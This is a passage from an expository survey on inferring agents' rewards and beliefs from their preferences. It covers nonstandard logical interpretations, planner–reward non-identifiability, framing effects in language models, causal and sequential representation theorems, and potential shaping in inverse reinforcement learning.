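The patients missed a connection between primitive tests. An agent can also miss one that follows from logic alone. Take these two tests:

- (t₁ and t₂) or t₃
- not ((not t₁ and not t₃) or (not t₂ and not t₃))

Two tests can be true in exactly the same cases, even though few people would see this at a glance. A standard test interpretation follows the rules for "and" and "not", so it must make both tests true in the same states. A *nonstandard* interpretation can assign any set of states to any test, so it can describe an agent that would pay more for a bet on the first test than for the same bet on the second.

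To define a standard interpretation, we only need to specify where the primitive tests are true, because the rules determine the rest, but for a nonstandard interpretation we have to specify every test separately, and the language contains infinitely many. Blume and colleagues therefore allow only a finite list of tests when they replace atoms with assignments of "true" and "false". If the list consists of t₁, t₂, t₃ and the two long tests, there are 32 assignments instead of 8 atoms. Their representation theorems still hold with this change.

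An observer may want to describe an agent that misses long equivalences but never accepts both a test t and its negation, "not t". An ordinary theory can't express this, because it only lists tests that must be true in every state. A nonstandard interpretation can satisfy any such list by making every test true in every state, including both t and "not t". Adding "not (t and not t)" to the theory doesn't help, since that interpretation makes this test true as well.

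Blume and colleagues solve the problem with *generalized theories*, which contain equations between sets of tests. An equation T₁ = T₂ requires that the tests in T₁ are all true in exactly the states where the tests in T₂ are all true. For example, suppose "false" is a test that is true in no state. The equation {t, not t} = {false} then prevents t and "not t" from being true in the same state. The observer can thus assume that the agent follows some rules of logic without assuming that it follows others.

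### How much an observer can explain away

In reward inference, an observer may see a robot avoid "the corridor with the locked door" but not "the corridor that isn't open", even though both phrases describe the same corridor. The observer can explain this with one utility function and a theory that doesn't treat the descriptions as equivalent, rather than with two sets of values. The observer can then predict that the robot would choose consistently if someone taught it the equivalence.

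But an observer who is free to choose the theory can explain almost any inconsistency of this kind. Suppose an agent chooses between x and y under twenty wordings of the same facts, and the observer treats the wordings as twenty unrelated primitive tests. There are over a million possible patterns of strict preference, and every one has an expected-utility representation, so no pattern could have counted against the observer's account. To construct the representation, the observer takes the atom where only the first wording is true and gives x a higher utility than y there if the agent preferred x under that wording, or a lower one if it preferred y. The observer does the same for the other nineteen wordings and gives x and y equal utilities in all remaining atoms.

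Cancellation can still fail within a single wording, for instance if the agent's preferences are cyclic. Blume and colleagues acknowledge that, when one can choose the state space, whether an agent shows framing effects is independent of whether its preferences have an expected-utility representation.

An observer can sometimes test a claim about the agent's theory, provided that the agent maximizes expected utility over some set of states. Suppose the claim is that the theory contains "t₁ if and only if t₂". Then the test "t₁ and not t₂" must be null, so the claim is false if the agent strictly prefers one of two programs that differ only when that test holds. Indifference supports the claim only if no test that the theory allows is null.

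If the observer doesn't assume expected utility, a strict preference shows only that either the agent's theory lacks the equivalence or the agent, like the patient who hates reading about deaths, doesn't maximize expected utility. People are also hard to test in practice, because anyone asked to suppose that 90 of 100 patients live and that it is false that 10 die will probably notice the connection, even if they had missed it before.

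### Rewards and planners

Separating an agent's mistakes from its values is equally hard however the options are written. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study this problem for inverse reinforcement learning. They assume that the observer knows the states, the dynamics and the agent's complete policy π, but not the reward R or the *planner* p, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

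Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy. To prove it, they choose the planner that outputs π whatever the reward. So the agent's behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they add that for any policy a machine follows on the agent's behalf, there is some reward for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

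Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They then consider three strange pairs that fit any policy π:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere
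- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

π is easy to construct from any compatible pair, by applying the planner to the reward, and each strange pair is easy to construct from π. The strange pairs are therefore never much more complex than the simplest compatible pair, so a preference for simplicity can't exclude them.

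The result about opposite rewards is more troubling. If a planner and reward (p, R) fit the behaviour, so does −R with a planner that reverses the sign back. The second pair takes only a few more symbols to describe, so simplicity barely distinguishes an agent that is good at getting what it wants from one that is equally good at getting the opposite of what it wants. Preferences over programs have the same problem, since an agent that maximizes the expected value of u ranks programs exactly as one that minimizes the expected value of −u. Blume and colleagues avoid this by assuming that agents maximize.

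Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, and argue but don't prove, that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one. A reasonable planner would have to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why the influence is greater for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and between people, and a person's own judgements can change over time. So a reasonable pair would contain a lot of information that isn't in the behaviour.

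One objection is that the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair has a description one symbol long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few symbols. This restriction seems fair, because designing the special language would require already knowing the correct pair.

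Critics have also objected that the argument would count against physics too. Physicists divide the history of the world into laws and starting conditions, and similar tricks would produce strange but simple divisions there, yet nobody concludes that physics is hopeless. A defender can accept the parallel and reply that a wrong division matters more when inferring values. Two divisions of the same history predict the same events, so a physicist loses little by choosing the wrong one, but a machine that takes R from the wrong pair and maximizes it will act differently from one that maximizes the right R.

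The conjecture is more open to doubt. If the brain works by applying a planner to something like a reward, the shortest description of a person's behaviour might include that planner and reward. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the strange ones. Even so, the observer couldn't use simplicity to choose between them, and the result about opposite rewards doesn't rely on the conjecture.

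Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation of behaviour can supply. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few such assumptions are enough. They simulated twelve agents moving around 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby rewards, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half the agents also chose their actions with some randomness. A neural network served as the planner.

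All the methods assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids. In the first, Shah and colleagues trained a network on 7,000 grids with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards on 1,000 others. The second method used no known rewards and assumed instead that the agent was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. They scored each inferred reward by having an optimal planner pursue it and measuring how much of the true reward the planner collected.

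| How the observer treats the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes it is optimal | 67% |
| Assumes it is Boltzmann rational | 80% |
| Learns it, with some rewards known | 90% |
| Learns it, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learns it, with no such starting point | 3% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one. The result in the last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since without a starting point, nothing led the network to the true reward rather than its opposite. The rewards it learned were useless, yet when the walls moved it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the network that started from an optimal planner. An observer therefore can't use accurate predictions as evidence of a correct reward.

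Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning the planner is much smaller than the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact planning algorithm. With the optimal agent, for example, an exact algorithm obtained 98 per cent of the reward, while the network with known rewards obtained 87 per cent. That conclusion holds only for the six agents that acted without randomness. Over all twelve, the exact algorithm averaged 72 per cent, well below both learning methods, because it did very badly with some of the random agents. The agents were also simple simulations, and real people probably don't have the same biases in every task.

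### Rewording questions for language models

Language models are convenient subjects for studying these problems because an experimenter can put both wordings to the same model in separate conversations, so the model can't see its first answer when it gives the second. The results also matter to anyone measuring a model's utilities from its choices.

Mistakes are clearest when a question has a correct answer. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) tests models on simple numerical comparisons, where the answer is "more", "less" or "equal", and finds that the phrasing pushes them towards errors in a particular direction. *FramingQA* (2026) keeps the evidence fixed but varies whether the question names the correct answer or a wrong one, and finds that models give inconsistent answers about the same fact. Neither paper asks the models what they prefer, so there is little reason to attribute these shifts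 to values.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between pairs of gambles. Swapping the order of the two options often changed what conversational models chose, but had almost no effect on reasoning models, which developers train to work through mathematical problems. Since the order doesn't affect the payoffs, the conversational models' changes of choice also look like mistakes.

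Ge and colleagues also replaced winnings with losses. A model might choose between a certain 3,500 and an 80 per cent chance of 5,000, first as money to win and then as money to lose. They count a model as consistent if it reverses its choice, as an agent that cares only about the average payoff would. But winning and losing money are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same one, so a model that doesn't reverse may have a different attitude to risk. Conversational models were sensitive to this change too, which could reflect their values rather than a mistake.

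A closer equivalence is between a 60 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of not succeeding. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on it, using 240 scenarios about medicine, money, careers and legal rights, each with four different probabilities. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Their answers changed with the wording in 32.4 per cent of cases, but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 per cent. In the most common change, a model answered "uncertain" when given the chance of success and "no" when given the matching chance of not succeeding.

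In a follow-up with three models, two answers to the same wording disagreed 7 per cent of the time, and answers to different wordings disagreed 34 per cent of the time. When the prompt stated both probabilities, disagreement between the two versions fell to 6.7 per cent, as one would expect if the models had missed that the wordings were equivalent. However, stating both probabilities also makes the prompts more alike, so a model that reacted to the words themselves would become more consistent too. When the prompts instead kept the original wording and told the models to work out the complementary probability, disagreement fell only to 23 per cent. Missing the equivalence therefore seems to explain part of the shift. The rest could come from models that ignored the instruction or from the effect of the wording itself.

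Wording also affected reasoning models in this experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that Ge and colleagues found insensitive to wording, changed its answer in a third of the original cases. Wording may matter more in requests for advice because they leave open how much risk is acceptable, whereas a model can choose between two gambles by comparing their average payoffs.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models problems in which a safe option saves a third of 600 people, or of some other stock, and a gamble saves all or none. When the models answered without reasoning first, they chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often if the text described losses rather than gains. In separate runs, the models could open up to two, three or four cards with further details before choosing. With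 a limit of four cards, the gap for GPT-4.1 was 4 points, compared with 62 without cards, but the gap for GPT-4o-mini was 66 points, compared with 60. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so a smaller gap doesn't show that a model had recognized that the two descriptions were equivalent.

With cards, most of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, which said that 400 people would die for certain. The matching version said that 200 would be saved and didn't mention the other 400. As Chandramouli and Gernand note, the two versions may not read as exact complements. A model that takes them literally could choose differently without making a mistake or having unusual values.

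The largest experiment has a similar problem. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a voting dilemma, 20 times in each of two wordings. Everyone who votes A survives, while those who vote B survive only if enough others also vote B. The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of trials when the wording began by stating that A voters would certainly survive, and in 68.8 per cent when it stated that everyone would survive if more than half chose B.

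Wang and Zhang treat the two wordings as logically equivalent, and the wordings do give the same result for every possible vote except an exact tie. But a voter also has to guess how others will vote, and the wording is evidence about that. After reading the first text, a model that cares about other people's lives might expect nearly everyone to vote A, but expect a close vote after reading the second. It would then have good reason to switch to B without any change in its values or failure of logic. Because the models could answer only "A" or "B", we can't tell from the experiment what votes they expected.

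## Plans of several steps and their causal effects

Every program in the 2021 theorem ends in a single primitive choice, but reward inference usually deals with agents that act repeatedly. In three later papers, Halpern and his co-authors extend the theorem to actions described by their effects, to sequences of such actions, and to agents that reason with causal models.

### Actions described by their effects

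In the original theory, "take the left corridor" is only a label. The language can't express what the choice changes, so no later test can depend on its result. In 2021, Bjorndahl and Halpern replaced the labels with actions of the form do(φ), meaning that the agent somehow makes the statement φ true. They build φ from the same primitive tests as the conditions. For example, a policy-maker can raise the minimum wage to $15, written do(MW = 15), or do nothing. Doing nothing is written do(true), because "true" already holds.

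An action now leads from one state to another, so states and outcomes are the same things. But do(MW = 15) does not fully determine the new state. For example, businesses might close, or employers might replace workers with machines. A *selection function* c specifies the new state, where c(ω, φ) is the state that results from making φ true in state ω. Philosophers use the same device to interpret sentences such as "if the minimum wage were $15, some businesses would close". They count this sentence as true if some businesses close in the $15-wage state closest to the actual state.

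The selection function is part of how the agent sees the world, so the observer has to infer it from the agent's preferences. Two policy-makers with the same values and the same beliefs about the present may disagree about the minimum wage because they expect different side effects. Suppose a door is closed and the lights are off. If a robot is then indifferent between do(door open) and do(door open and lights off), it acts as if opening the door leaves the lights off. Bjorndahl and Halpern use such indifferences to define closeness. For atoms W, X and Y, X is at least as close to W as Y is if the agent, given W, is indifferent between do(X or Y) and do(X).

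They add three axioms to cancellation:

- **Centering.** If ψ implies φ, the agent is indifferent between "if ψ then do(φ) else do(true)" and doing nothing. Making something true when it is already true changes nothing.
- **Sufficiently specific conditions.** Suppose φ is equivalent to "φ₁ or … or φₙ". Then, given any atom, there is some φᵢ for which the agent is indifferent between do(φ) and do(φᵢ). The same φᵢ must also be as good as any statement between the two, meaning one that φᵢ implies and that implies φ.
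- **Transitivity of closeness.** If X is at least as close to W as Y is, and Y is at least as close as Z, then X is at least as close as Z.

The second axiom is demanding because it requires the policy-maker to treat do(MW = 15) as equivalent to either "raise the wage and businesses close" or "raise the wage and businesses stay open". A policy-maker who thinks a higher wage is as likely as not to close businesses will rank do(MW = 15) between the two, which violates the axiom. To avoid the violation, the language would need a further test that settles in advance which will happen. The agent must also have preferences about making true each atom and each pair of atoms joined by "or". With ten primitive tests, there are 1,024 atoms and 523,776 such pairs.

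Given the axioms, Bjorndahl and Halpern construct states that are pairs of atoms, one for how things are and one for how they were before the action. They separate probability from utility as in the earlier theorem. Because each state includes the earlier atom, the utility can depend on the past. For example, an open door may be worth more to the robot if the door was closed before.

### Doing one thing and then another

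In 2023, Bjorndahl and Halpern added sequences. The plan α; β means "do α, then do β", and its result comes from applying β to whatever state α leads to. One of their examples is ringing a doorbell once, then again if nobody answers.

The atom that holds at the start no longer determines everything a plan does. In the plan "if the door is locked then unlock it; if the lights are off then switch them on", the starting atom determines whether the robot unlocks the door, but unlocking it might affect the lights. Bjorndahl and Halpern therefore describe a plan by its *canonical action*, which gives, for each starting atom, the plan's first step followed by a standard list of what to do next in every atom that might then hold.

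Two lists of plans now match if, for each starting atom, every combination of first step and continuation appears equally often in both. Theorem 1 of the 2023 paper states that complete and transitive preferences that satisfy this form of cancellation have an expected-utility representation with a selection function.

This form of cancellation constrains the later steps only weakly, because it treats each continuation as an indivisible whole. The robot discussed earlier ranked nine one-step programs in an order that violates cancellation. If it first goes to the fork between the corridors and then follows one of the nine, it has nine longer plans with the same first step but different continuations. Two lists of these plans match only if they contain exactly the same plans, so cancellation requires only that the ranking be reflexive and transitive. The robot can therefore rank the longer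 plans in the same order as the one-step programs and still satisfy the axiom.

### Trees with equal probabilities

The representation can accommodate such a robot because its states are very detailed. Each one contains an *ordered tree*. The root is labelled with the atom that holds at the start. It has one child node for each atom that might hold after the first step, each of those has one child for each atom that might hold after the second, and so on. Every node above the bottom row also lists the atoms below it from nearest to farthest.

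Suppose that the tests are "the door is open" and "the lights are on", and that the list at the root is:

1. closed, lights on
2. closed, lights off
3. open, lights off
4. open, lights on

The action do(open or lights on) moves to the first item, and do(open or lights off) moves to the second. A further step would use the list at the new node. A state also contains a *progress function*, which records where the plan has led and where it would have led from nodes it never reached.

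With two tests there are four atoms, so the root can have any of four labels, and each list can be in any of 4! = 24 orders. A tree of depth 1 has one list, so there are 4 × 24 = 96 such trees. A tree of depth 2 has five lists, so there are 4 × 24⁵ = 31,850,496. A tree of depth 3 has 21 lists, so there are about 4 × 10²⁹.

The proof gives every tree the same probability. At depth 1, each of the 96 trees has probability 1/96, and each atom is at the root of 24 of them. Every agent therefore starts with a probability of 1/4 for each atom, even an agent that would bet heavily on the door being open. All orders are also equally likely, so do(open or lights on) leads to each of the three atoms that satisfy it with probability 1/3. None of these probabilities represent the agent's beliefs, and the utility contains all the information about its preferences.

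To see how much the utility can absorb, take an agent that is indifferent between do(open) and do(closed) but strictly prefers do(open or closed) to both. The axiom about sufficiently specific conditions would rule this agent out, but the 2023 theorem doesn't include that axiom. With one test and a given starting atom, there are two trees, each with a probability of one half. These utilities represent the agent:

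| | Tree in which "open" is nearer | Tree in which "closed" is nearer |
|---|---|---|
| Door ends up open | 10 | −10 |
| Door ends up closed | −10 | 10 |

Both do(open) and do(closed) have an expected utility of 0. But do(open or closed) opens the door in the first tree and closes it in the second, so its expected utility is 10. An observer could not use this utility as a reward for open doors, because it depends on a hidden order. Bjorndahl and Halpern expect that axioms restricting the selection function, like the 2021 axioms, could be added without much trouble.

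The proof also has a gap where it combines plans of all lengths. Bjorndahl and Halpern construct a utility for each maximum length and then take a limit, but the utility difference behind a strict preference can shrink to zero in the limit. Suppose a robot cares first about what its plan does if the door is locked, and considers the unlocked case only to break ties. If the door is locked, each extra knock is better, but using a key is better than any number of knocks. If the door is unlocked, going left is better than going right by some amount d. Every extra knock must then be worth more than d, so enough knocks must be worth more than the key, which contradicts the robot's preferences. These preferences satisfy cancellation because the robot compares two scores in a fixed order, and each score adds up across atoms. The theorem therefore holds for plans up to any fixed length, but for all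 lengths at once it needs another axiom to exclude priorities like these.

### Causal beliefs from preferences

Statisticians and computer scientists more often describe effects with Judea Pearl's *causal models* than with closest states. A causal model has *exogenous* variables, whose values come from outside the model, and *endogenous* variables, whose values follow from equations. An intervention do[Y ← y] replaces the equation for Y with the constant y and leaves the other equations unchanged. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making* (2024), Halpern and Piermont infer the equations an agent believes in from its preferences over interventions, including conditional ones.

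In their example, the US Federal Reserve sets the interest rate. Every variable is 0 (low) or 1 (high), and the economy's growth is exogenous:

inflation = 1 − rate

employment = 1 − rate × (1 − growth)

The Fed's utility is 2 × employment − inflation, which gives:

| | High growth | Low growth |
|---|---|---|
| Set a high rate | 2 | 0 |
| Set a low rate | 1 | 1 |

If high growth has probability g, a high rate is worth 2g and a low rate is worth 1, so the Fed prefers the high rate when g is above one half. The plan "if growth is high then set a high rate else set a low rate" is worth 1 + g, which is better than either rate alone unless the Fed is certain about growth.

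The theorem works in the other direction, inferring equations from preferences. Suppose growth is low, and the Fed compares "set a high rate" with "set a high rate and make employment low". If a high rate already makes employment low, the extra intervention changes nothing, so the Fed should be indifferent. If the extra intervention instead made employment high, the utility would rise from 0 to 2. So if the Fed is indifferent to adding "make employment low" but not to adding "make employment high", we can infer that it believes a high rate causes low employment when growth is low.

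Halpern and Piermont use this indifference test in three of their five axioms:

1. Cancellation holds, with atoms that list the values of all variables.
2. For each setting of the exogenous variables, at most one atom is non-null. The agent is therefore uncertain only about the exogenous variables and not about the equations.
3. After any intervention, every other variable has at least one value that passes the indifference test.
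4. Setting variables to the values they already have leaves the other variables at their actual values.
5. Influence never runs in a circle.

An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when some causal model, some probability over the exogenous variables and some utility over atoms represent its preferences. The model is unique exactly when a stronger version of the third axiom also holds, which requires that in every non-null atom, after any intervention, every other variable has *exactly one* value that passes the test. Even then, the model is unique only for non-null settings of the exogenous variables.

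The stronger axiom fails when the agent doesn't care about a difference. Let X be 0, 1 or 2, and let U be an exogenous variable that is certain to be 1. One model has the equation X = U and another has X = 2U. An agent that values X = 1 and X = 2 equally gives no sign of which equation it believes. (The printed example makes U certain to be 0, but the two models agree in that case.)

The result identifies the agent's causal beliefs but not its probability or utility. Interventions never change exogenous variables such as growth, so every outcome the agent could reach under high growth is an atom that includes high growth. Utility can vary with growth under the theorem, so the preferences again determine only the product of probability and utility.

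This also limits what an observer can learn about uncertain causal beliefs. Halpern and Piermont represent such uncertainty by adding an exogenous variable that acts as a switch. For example, in the equation inflation = 1 − rate × U\*, the interest rate affects inflation only if U\* = 1. The strength of the Fed's belief in the effect is then the probability that U\* = 1. An observer who sees only the Fed's preferences cannot separate this probability from how much the Fed cares about each case.

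Some of the comparisons are also hypothetical, since no central bank can set employment directly. In *Causality*, Schenone (2017) instead considers an agent who first chooses an intervention and then bets money on the remaining variables. One variable causes another if changing the first, with all the others held fixed, changes the agent's betting odds on the second. The bets reveal these odds only if money is worth the same to the agent whatever happens. According to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), ordinary choices between actions can also identify an agent's causal model, though they can't distinguish between models that make the same predictions. This requires strong assumptions, including that the observer already knows the agent's utility, which is what reward inference is meant to find.

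An observer can't fill this gap by assuming that experience has corrected the agent's causal model. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, describe a tribe that performs a ritual every morning because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, so the tribe never sees evidence against its belief. Halpern et al. call this a steady state, in which the action the agent believes is best produces only observations that its beliefs can explain.

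The causal theorem covers only one-step decisions. *Subjective Causality*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that sequences would work differently in causal models than with selection functions. In a causal model, intervening on Y and then on Z has the same result as doing so in the opposite order, but with a selection function the order can matter, because the first step changes which states are closest.

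### What a reward for each step requires

The goal of reward inference is to find a *Markov reward*, which is more specific than a utility over final states. A Markov reward gives each step a number that depends only on that step, and the agent adds up these numbers over time, with discounting. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which preferences can be represented by such a reward.

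They start with preferences over lotteries between *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Four standard axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) guarantee a utility u for every history. One could define the reward for a step as the change in u that it brings, but that reward might depend on everything that happened before. To exclude this, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t·A be the step t followed by A, where A and B are histories or lotteries between them. For each step t, with a discount γ between 0 and 1, the agent must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

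- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A otherwise

In other words, putting t first must multiply the difference in value between A and B by γ. For example, suppose t is a one-minute wait with a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.9, A is worth 10, and B is worth 0. Then t·A is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and t·B is worth −1. Both lotteries are worth 8/1.9, or about 4.2.

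Preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when there is a reward r for which

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

for every step t and history h. The reward is unique except for its unit. This is a much stronger result than any of the program theorems offers, but it also starts from much more. The theorist supplies the list of possible observations, and every lottery has stated odds, so there are no beliefs to separate from the reward.

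Blume and colleagues' theorem for programs with lotteries has counterparts to the first four axioms, but its programs have only one step. The theorems about do(φ) and about interventions have no lotteries, so independence and continuity cannot be stated in them. None of the program theorems includes anything like the fifth axiom. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, point out that without an axiom linking earlier and later events, the utilities of overlapping sequences need not be related. The nine plans that start at the fork show that this is also true in the sequential theorem. The trees also allow the effects of an action to depend on the past, because two nodes with the same atom can have different lists below them.

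Bowling and colleagues show that, if discounts above 1 are allowed, the fifth axiom can be replaced with a simpler one, *memorylessness*: the agent ranks t·A above t·B exactly when it ranks A above B. This would not be reasonable for programs, because the value of a plan depends on what its first step causes, which a history would already record. For example, a robot may prefer the right corridor to the left one, yet prefer "unlock the door, then go left" to "unlock the door, then go right".

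A version for programs would have to hold the situation after the first step fixed. For any non-null atom b, it could require the agent to rank "do(b); α" above "do(b); β" exactly when the agent prefers α to β given b. This is reasonable only if the tests cover everything about the past that matters to the agent. Even then, without lotteries, the requirement would constrain the order of the plans but not the size of the discount. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) uses a similar axiom for Markov decision processes, requiring today's ranking of tomorrow's plans to agree with tomorrow's ranking. To apply it, the observer has to know the probabilities of the next state, but in reward inference these may also be unknown.

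Agents can have good reasons to violate these axioms. A robot that has to inspect both corridors may not care which one it takes first, but will want to return by the other. Its ranking of left and right on the way back depends on which corridor it took on the way out, so it violates memorylessness. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward in their environment. For the robot, adding the outward route to the description of the state restores memorylessness, but again makes the reward depend on the choice of states.

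A robot that serves two people who discount the future at different rates has a similar problem. Suppose it gives them equal weight at the start, and one has a discount factor of 0.9 per minute and the other 0.5. Three minutes later, their weights are 0.729 and 0.125, so the robot should favour the more patient person by nearly six to one. The same situation then calls for different choices at different times. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows some dependence on the past by having the agent carry a running summary of it from step to step, but still requires today's and tomorrow's rankings to agree.

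Continuity fails for agents with absolute priorities, such as the robot with the key. Shakerinava and colleagues show that dropping continuity turns the reward into a list of numbers, which the agent compares in order. The first number could be the probability of avoiding an accident and the second the speed of delivery, so that no gain in speed would justify any increase in risk. An observer who models such an agent with a single-number reward will wrongly infer that it trades safety for speed at some rate.

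Independence conflicts with a common rule for linking reward to behaviour, under which the agent gives up some reward to act more randomly. Such an agent prefers a random mixture of two equally good actions to either of them, while independence requires it to be indifferent. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) resolves the conflict by applying independence only to randomness in the environment. In a program, however, ½a + ½b is an instruction to choose at random, so an agent that values its own randomness violates the lottery form of cancellation.

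The histories in Bowling and colleagues' theorem end, but someone who compares two short stretches of behaviour may also think about what would come next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models such comparisons by scoring each stretch as the reward so far plus the value the agent expects afterwards. Suppose one robot has delivered a small parcel and is now stuck, while another has delivered nothing but is about to reach the post room with a large one. A preference for the second robot's behaviour partly reflects a belief about how the trip will end, so an observer who reads it only as a judgement of what has happened so far will infer the wrong reward.

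## Inferring reward when the agent's beliefs about the world are unknown

The argument for rescuing reward inference started from the premise that it goes wrong because the observer has to supply the agent's states and beliefs. To test the part about beliefs, suppose the observer and the agent agree on the list of states. The observer may still be wrong about the agent's reward, the dynamics the agent believes in, or the rule that links both to its behaviour.

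### What behaviour reveals when the dynamics are known

In the easiest case, the agent and the observer both know the true dynamics. Even then, many rewards produce the same behaviour. One way to get from one such reward to another is *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and change the reward for going from s to s′ by action a to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

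The agent receives γΦ(s′) when it enters s′ and loses Φ(s′) one step later. These two amounts are equal after discounting, so they cancel. The only term left is −Φ for the starting state, which the agent can't change.

Take a robot that is either at the lift or in the post room, and that can stay or move at each step. Its discount factor is 0.9. Setting Φ to 0 at the lift and 20 in the post room turns the first reward below into the second:

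| Step | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the lift | 0 | 0 |
| Go from the lift to the post room | 0 | 18 |
| Stay in the post room | 1 | −1 |
| Go back to the lift | 0 | −20 |

A reward of 1 at every step, forever, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From the lift, going to the post room and staying there is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the first reward and 18 − 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the second. Under both rewards, waiting at the lift is worth 0, and once the robot is in the post room, staying for good is worth 10 more than leaving for good. A robot with either reward goes to the post room and stays there, so the observer can't tell whether it likes the room, or dislikes it but would lose even more by leaving.

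A reward can also depend on how an action turns out. If a robot that goes left finds the door open six times in ten and locked otherwise, its average reward is 0.6 whether it gets 1 for an open door and 0 for a locked one, or 0 for an open door and 1.5 for a locked one. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the term *S′-redistribution* for this kind of change, which moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average for each action the same.

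Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that potential shaping and S′-redistribution are the only changes to the reward that leave the policy unchanged when the agent is Boltzmann-rational or gives up some reward to act more randomly. So if the observer has the right dynamics, discount factor and rule for how the agent chooses actions, any reward that fits the behaviour also ranks every policy in that environment as the agent would. An observer who assumes that the agent acts optimally learns less, because two rewards can share a best policy but rank the others differently.

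Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the whole set of rewards that fit a given policy π, for an agent that gives up some reward to act more randomly. Let T(s′|s, a) be the probability of each next state, and let λ be the weight the agent puts on randomness. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)·v(s′),

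where the sum runs over the next states, is a reward under which the agent follows exactly π, and v(s) is the long-run value of each state. The policy places no restriction on v. With 100 states and four actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies 300, since the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which leaves 100 free. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the formula already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

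This ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing changes. But suppose a planner uses the inferred reward with a discount factor of 0.95, so that a reward of 1 per step is worth 20. Going to the post room is worth 0.95 × 20 = 19 under the first reward and 18 − 0.95 × 20 = −1 under the second. With the second reward, the planner would leave the robot at the lift.

The same reversal can help the observer. If the robot sometimes acted with a discount factor of 0.95, its behaviour would show which of the two rewards it had. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the agent has the same reward in both. Changing the environment is usually more practical. But each time, the observer has to use the T that the agent believes in.

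### One policy, two pairs of reward and belief

An observer who watches for long enough can estimate the real transition probabilities by counting what follows each action, but the counts don't show what the agent expected.

Suppose a robot can reach the post room by a long route or by a shortcut across a wet floor. The long route is worth 0. The shortcut saves time worth 0.5, but the robot may slip. Here are two descriptions of it:

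| | Believed chance of slipping | Cost of a slip | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful robot | 50% | 2 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Fragile robot | 10% | 10 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |

Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 2, each robot takes the shortcut on 27 per cent of trips, so an observer cannot use any record of choices between these routes to favour one description over the other. The choices determine only the believed chance of a slip multiplied by the utility lost in a slip, just as preferences over programs determine only the number u, which an observer can split into a probability and a utility in many ways.

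Now suppose that, in the logs, robots on the shortcut slip one time in ten. A planner who uses this figure with the fearful robot's reward values the shortcut at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and takes it, correcting the robot's mistake. With the fragile robot's reward, the shortcut is still worth −0.5, so the planner respects a sensible precaution and takes the long route. A fearful robot that kept learning from its own slips would eventually stop being fearful, so if the robot still avoided the shortcut, that would be a reason to prefer the second description. But a robot whose training has ended may never revise its beliefs.

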